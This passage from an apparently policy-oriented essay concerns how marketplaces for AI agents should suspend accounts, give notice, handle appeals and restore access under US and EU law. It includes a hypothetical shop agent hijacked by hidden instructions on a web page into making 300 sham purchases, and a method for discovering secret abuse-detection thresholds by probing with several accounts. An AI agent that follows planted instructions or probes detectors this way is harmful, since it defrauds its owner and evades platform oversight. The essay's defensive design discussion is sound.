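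The United States has no AI-specific law that lets an authority halt a running system. The order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, had not become law when Perez wrote in October. Courts can use other laws to order a company to stop, but this can be slow and uncertain, as in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system if they had not lacked the legal power or the technical means. They lacked the legal power in 506 of these. Among autonomous systems, they lacked the technical means in 30 of 35 cases, but only six of those 30 involved software agents. Six cases are too few to tell whether better laws or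 better technical controls would do more to stop malicious agents on a marketplace.

None of the seven binding laws fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may resume. For now, a platform has to cover these points in its own terms of service, and reserve the right there to suspend an agent before proving misconduct.

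## Notice, appeal and reinstatement

In February 2026 Google cut off customers who were using its AI models through OpenClaw, the framework that MJ Rathbun also ran on. They had reportedly broken Google's terms of service by connecting OpenClaw with login tokens from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote on 23 February that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others and that Google had needed to stop that usage quickly. He also conceded that some of these customers had not known about the rule, and promised them a way to regain access (The Indian Express, 2026).

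Users on Google's developer forum said they lost access without warning. In the thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a subscriber quotes the message they saw: "This service has been disabled in this account for violation of Terms of Service." It didn't identify the rule or say how long the ban would last, and the subscriber received no email. Another user in the thread reported losing access to all their cloud projects, including the backups. The user who started *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* submitted Google's appeal form several times and got no reply. These reports come from the users themselves, and Google may have had evidence of abuse that they left out.

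A reply on the forum then announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". Wilson0910 had asked for a review of one account in *Antigravity service disabled* and got the same answer. Some users regained access, but one wrote a month later that the problem persisted, and *Request for Account Review* (2026) describes another silent ban in mid-April. Lifting every ban helped customers who had made an honest mistake. It presumably also readmitted anyone who had abused the service on purpose, and nobody learned from it whether the original decision had been right.

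Eliza Labs, which develops the open-source agent framework elizaOS, sued X in August 2025. It alleged that X had suspended its account and its founder's without warning or justification, according to blocmates' *X Faces Federal Lawsuit From Eliza Labs Over Account Suspension, Licensing Dispute* (2025). MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025) reports that the company also accused X of wanting to pressure it into buying an expensive developer's licence. The founder said in a statement quoted in The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* that he had asked X for a decision week after week and never got one.

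No court decided whether any of this was true. Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025) reports that a California court sent the case to Texas in October because Eliza Labs had agreed to the choice of court in X's terms of service. In December the Texas court dismissed the claims at Eliza Labs' request. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) notes that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the company can't bring the claims again.

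Other owners may not get even that far in the United States. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many lawsuits over what they host or remove, protected X from claims over a suspended account. The user alleged that an AI system had selected the account, but X was still immune, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. Many owners therefore have only the platform's own appeal procedure to rely on.

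### A workable procedure

The online shop's hijacked agent was buying 20 worthless translations a minute. The marketplace suspended it at 14:15, after 300 purchases totaling $1,500, and the shop's owner does not yet know about the attack. A useful notice to the owner might contain the following.

| Part of the notice | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Your agent can't make payments. You can still read listings, download your records and write to sellers. |
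| Rule | Section 6 of the terms: no sham purchases |
| Evidence | 300 payments to one seller from 14:00 to 14:15, for files without usable text. Your agent usually makes three in that time. |
| Decision | An automatic check raised the alert, and an employee ordered the suspension. |
| Duration | Seven days, unless we write to you with reasons for extending it |
| Appeal | You have six months. A different employee will answer within two days. Please send your agent's log from 13:00 onwards. |

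The notice, like a warning, has to reach the owner directly. The marketplace should use contact details that the agent can't change, so that someone who hijacks the agent can't redirect the message.

During the review, the marketplace should restrict only what the evidence concerns. The shop's agent made bad payments, so the marketplace has reason to block payments but not to lock the owner out of old invoices. If Google had limited every restriction to Antigravity, the user who lost the backups could have carried on with unrelated work.

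The owner can have months to appeal, but the marketplace has to answer quickly, because an appeal can't shorten a seven-day suspension if the answer takes eight days. If the marketplace misses its deadline, it could reopen the account with a low spending limit until it decides. In cases of malware or stolen credentials, where this would be too dangerous, a senior employee could extend the suspension but should have to explain each extension in writing.

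The reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision and does not answer to the person who did. Suppose the owner sends a log in which the agent, at 13:58, reads a web page with hidden instructions to buy from the hijacker. The reviewer checks that the log is genuine, tests whether the page causes the behaviour, and concludes that the purchases were a sham but that the owner had no part in them. The reply should state both findings and respond to the owner's argument, so that the owner knows what to dispute next.

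### How much evidence to disclose

An owner can't answer an accusation without knowing what the agent is supposed to have done. But if the notice says "we flag agents with more than eight refund requests a day", cheats can learn to stop at eight. The operator can usually avoid this by describing the conduct and leaving out the detector's settings. For example, a marketplace could write "Two of your 14 claims report damage to parcels that are still in transit", which is specific enough for the owner to answer. This reveals that the marketplace checks delivery records, but a cheat who knows this has to wait until a parcel arrives before claiming it was damaged.

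Keeping the threshold secret gives only limited protection. Suppose the limit could be any whole number from 1 to 100. A cheat can make 50 requests with one account, then try 25 or 75 with the next, depending on whether the marketplace flagged the first. Halving the range each time reveals the limit with at most seven accounts. At $20 per identity, that costs at most $140, plus the price of the goods. An operator could make the discovered limit less useful by varying it at random from day to day.

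Evidence may also be sensitive because it might identify a customer who complained or a test account that the operator wants to use again. An independent reviewer could examine all the evidence and give the owner a summary. If a summary detailed enough to give the owner a fair chance to reply would reveal too much, the operator should find other evidence before imposing a ban.

### What EU law requires

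In the *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU set minimum standards for many of these steps.

| Article | What it requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services must give affected users specific reasons: the restriction and its duration, the facts, any use of automation, the rule, and how to challenge the decision | The service must know the user's contact details; deceptive, high-volume commercial content gets no statement |
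| 20 | Online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and must not decide them by automation alone | Small platforms are exempt |
| 21 | Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide | The body's decision does not bind the platform; small platforms are exempt |
| 23 | Platforms must suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning, and stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones | The duty to warn does not cover ordinary breaches of the terms; small platforms are exempt |

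The exemption comes from Article 19. *All DSA Articles*, an unofficial guide, summarises it as covering micro and small platforms. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A new marketplace for agents would often qualify, but it would still have to give reasons under Article 17.

The Digital Services Act and the platform-to-business regulation discussed below have no specific rules for accounts operated by AI agents, so how they apply is a matter of interpretation. The Digital Services Act protects a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, so the rights most plausibly belong to the agent's owner, even if the agent opened the account. Article 20 does not appear to stop an owner from having an agent write the complaint.

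The act may not cover every sanction. Article 17 applies when a service restricts someone because of information they provided. A scam post clearly counts, and a false refund claim arguably does. Google's customers lost access because of the software they had connected, so their case may fall outside the article. The article may also not apply when a shop such as Amazon blocks an outside agent but leaves the customer's own account open.

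The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 gives sellers more protection against losing their accounts. Under Article 4, a platform that restricts or suspends a business user must provide reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it ends the service entirely, it must give reasons at least 30 days in advance, unless the law requires faster action or the seller has repeatedly broken the terms. If the platform reverses a suspension, it must restore the seller's access without undue delay, including access to data from before the suspension.

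These rules protect businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there. Read literally, they would not help the reseller, whose agent buys stock on the marketplace. They also might not help an agent that sells translations only to other companies' agents, because its customers are not consumers.

The regulation was still in force in late October 2026, but it may not last. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed repealing it. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed a position that would repeal only parts of it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported, so negotiations on a final text could not begin.

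National authorities continued to enforce the P2B Regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes how the Italian regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and how Booking changed its terms in January 2026 to meet a French deadline.

The law firm Kennedys, in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal*, describes the planned repeals as a consolidation of existing rules rather than a withdrawal of protections. But the Digital Services Act does not generally require 30 days' notice before a termination, so sellers would lose that protection unless lawmakers kept it. Some provisions may remain in force temporarily because other laws refer to them. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Digital Markets Act uses the P2B Regulation's definitions. BILL's *Simplification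 of the digital legislative framework*, an AI-written summary of the proposal, gives the end of 2032 as the latest date for any remaining provisions.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Suppose a marketplace suspends 200 agents. Their owners appeal 60 of the suspensions, and reviewers reverse 24 because the marketplace made an error. The appeal success rate is 24/60, or 40%. If those reversals were right, at least 24 of the 200 suspensions, or 12%, were wrong.

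The true figure could be much higher, because nobody has reviewed the 140 suspensions that owners did not appeal. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be another 56 mistakes, for a total of 80, or 40% of all suspensions. That estimate is probably too high, since guilty owners have less reason to appeal. But some innocent owners will have given up, and others may never have learned of the suspension.

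The marketplace can get a better estimate by reviewing some of the 140 unappealed suspensions itself. If it draws 50 at random and finds five mistakes, the best estimate is 14 mistakes among the 140 and 38 in total, or 19% of all suspensions. Because the sample is small, the range is wide, roughly 15% to 27%. The estimate also leaves out any suspensions that reviewers wrongly upheld among the 60 appeals.

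When the marketplace calculates its error rate, it should count only reversals that corrected a mistake. It should separately record reversals made out of leniency or because the owner has since fixed the agent. Otherwise, Google's mass unban would look like a 100% error rate, even though many of the customers had broken the rule.

Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms' decisions. The European Commission has reported that certified dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, but many of those were default rulings, which it made because the platform had not supplied the content.

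These figures do not show that platforms get half their decisions wrong, because people who take a dispute to an outside body are a small and unusually determined group. Most of the disputes also concerned people's posts, not agents' dealings, and comparable figures for agents do not seem to exist yet. A marketplace that wants others to trust its sanctions could publish the number of suspensions, appeals and reversals for error, along with the results of its random reviews.

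### Bulk appeals, repeated errors and delay

An owner with 1,000 suspended agents can have them file 1,000 appeals in a few minutes. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need 250 hours to read them, and honest owners would have to wait longer for a decision. The marketplace can reduce the backlog by accepting only one appeal per owner for each incident. If all 1,000 agents used the same extension, the reviewer can decide once whether the extension caused the violations, then review individually only the agents that behaved differently.

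A refundable fee would discourage mass appeals, but Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to handle complaints free of charge. Under Article 23, they can instead warn an owner who keeps filing baseless complaints and then stop processing that owner's complaints. Reviewers should give little weight to how persuasive an appeal sounds, since anybody can have a language model write a persuasive one.

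If a platform answers automated appeals with automated reviews, the reviewing model may repeat the mistake that led to the suspension. Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary* says that some of Google's customers reported automated rejection emails when they appealed. Suppose a model wrongly suspends 40 agents and all their owners appeal. A human reviewer who recognises 80% of such errors would restore 32 accounts. The same model, reading the same files again, might reverse its decision in only 10% of cases and restore four.

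The marketplace might then take its low reversal rate as proof that its suspensions were accurate. To test whether the reviewer catches wrongful suspensions, it can mix cases of agents that experts have already found innocent into the queue and count how many the reviewer clears.

Other owners never appeal because they never learn of the sanction. Their email address may be out of date, or a hijacker may have changed it. An operator that gets no response should try a second channel, such as the contact details from the original identity check. Under Article 20, the six months begin only when the platform informs the user. When a marketplace removes a malicious extension, the people who installed it may also not know why their agents stopped working. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to notify them within a published time limit.

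Even a successful appeal can come too late. A shop with $3,000 in savings and fixed costs of $150 a day can survive 20 days without income. If an outside body took the full 90 days to decide the appeal, the shop's fixed costs would reach $13,500. The operator could let such a shop keep trading while it holds the disputed share of the payments, or it could first decide appeals from businesses that depend on their accounts.

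### Arbitration and juries paid by deposit

An owner who loses the internal appeal may want a decision from someone outside the platform. In arbitration, both sides agree in advance to accept the ruling of a private judge, called an arbitrator. The arbitrator can hear witnesses, examine confidential evidence and order the platform to reopen an account, and courts in most countries will enforce the ruling. But if an arbitrator charges $1,500, an owner is unlikely to use one for a $300 dispute unless the platform pays. A platform that chooses and pays the arbitrators can influence them, because they may want its next case.

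Juries paid by deposit are cheaper. Kleros, which has run them on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens. The more someone stakes, the more likely they are to serve. Jurors who vote with the majority receive a fee and a share of the tokens that the minority loses. If three jurors each have an 80% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

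0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The payment rewards jurors for predicting the majority vote, which may be wrong. If the file makes an innocent owner look guilty at first glance, a juror who realizes the owner is innocent may still vote "guilty" to protect the deposit. The jurors' votes may also not be independent if they rely on the same language model to read the evidence.

Wealthy participants can try to buy the outcome by staking many tokens. Someone who holds 30% of the staked tokens has about a 22% chance of controlling at least two of three jurors. Kleros counters this by enlarging the jury on appeal, from three to seven and then to 15. With 15 jurors, the same person's chance of controlling a majority falls to about 5%, but larger juries cost more and take longer.

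A deposit-paid jury seems acceptable for a small dispute over whether a translation was usable, where the money is already in escrow and the jurors can see the evidence. It suits a permanent ban much less well, because bans often depend on confidential records and the jury can't reopen an account unless the platform has agreed to obey it. Arbitration is better for bans, ideally with an arbitrator both sides select and a fee the platform refunds if the owner wins.

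An open registry has no central operator who could carry out a ruling on appeal. Under ERC-8004, an agent can publish a response to a false rating, but only the reviewer who gave the rating can revoke it. If the reviewer won't, the agent's owner has to persuade each service that calculates scores from the registry to ignore the rating, and those services may disagree. The services could agree to follow the same panel of arbitrators, but any that refused would still show the old score.

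### Restoring access, money and reputation

What the owner should get back depends on why the appeal succeeded.

| Finding | Access | Money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace made an error | Full access at once | Release of held payments; return of any fine or forfeited deposit | No strike; score recalculated |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Access after a repair, with new credentials | Return of what the marketplace can recover | No strike; a temporary note about the incident |
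| The owner broke the rule, but the sanction was too harsh | Access when the shorter sanction ends | Return of the excess | The strike remains |

The shop falls in the second row. Its owner blocks the page that hijacked the agent, and the marketplace issues new credentials and returns the $1,500 it froze in the hijacker's account. The 300 sham purchases no longer count in anyone's reputation score. The temporary note is a compromise because the owner did nothing wrong, but sellers have a legitimate interest in knowing that someone recently took over the agent. The note could expire after 30 days without another incident.

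Reopening an account doesn't automatically repair its reputation. If a score counts the days on which customers paid, as one version of Anduin does, a wrongful suspension would affect it in the same way as a loss of customer interest. The marketplace should leave the days of the suspension out of the calculation. It should also send a correction to every seller it told about the suspension and to any platform that copied the ban. Copied bans should expire unless the original platform renews them, because a correction may not reach every platform.

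The marketplace could also compensate owners for its errors. If a week's wrongful suspension costs an owner $300, the 24 mistakes in the earlier example cost $7,200. Having to pay this amount would give the marketplace a financial reason to suspend fewer innocent owners and to decide their appeals sooner.
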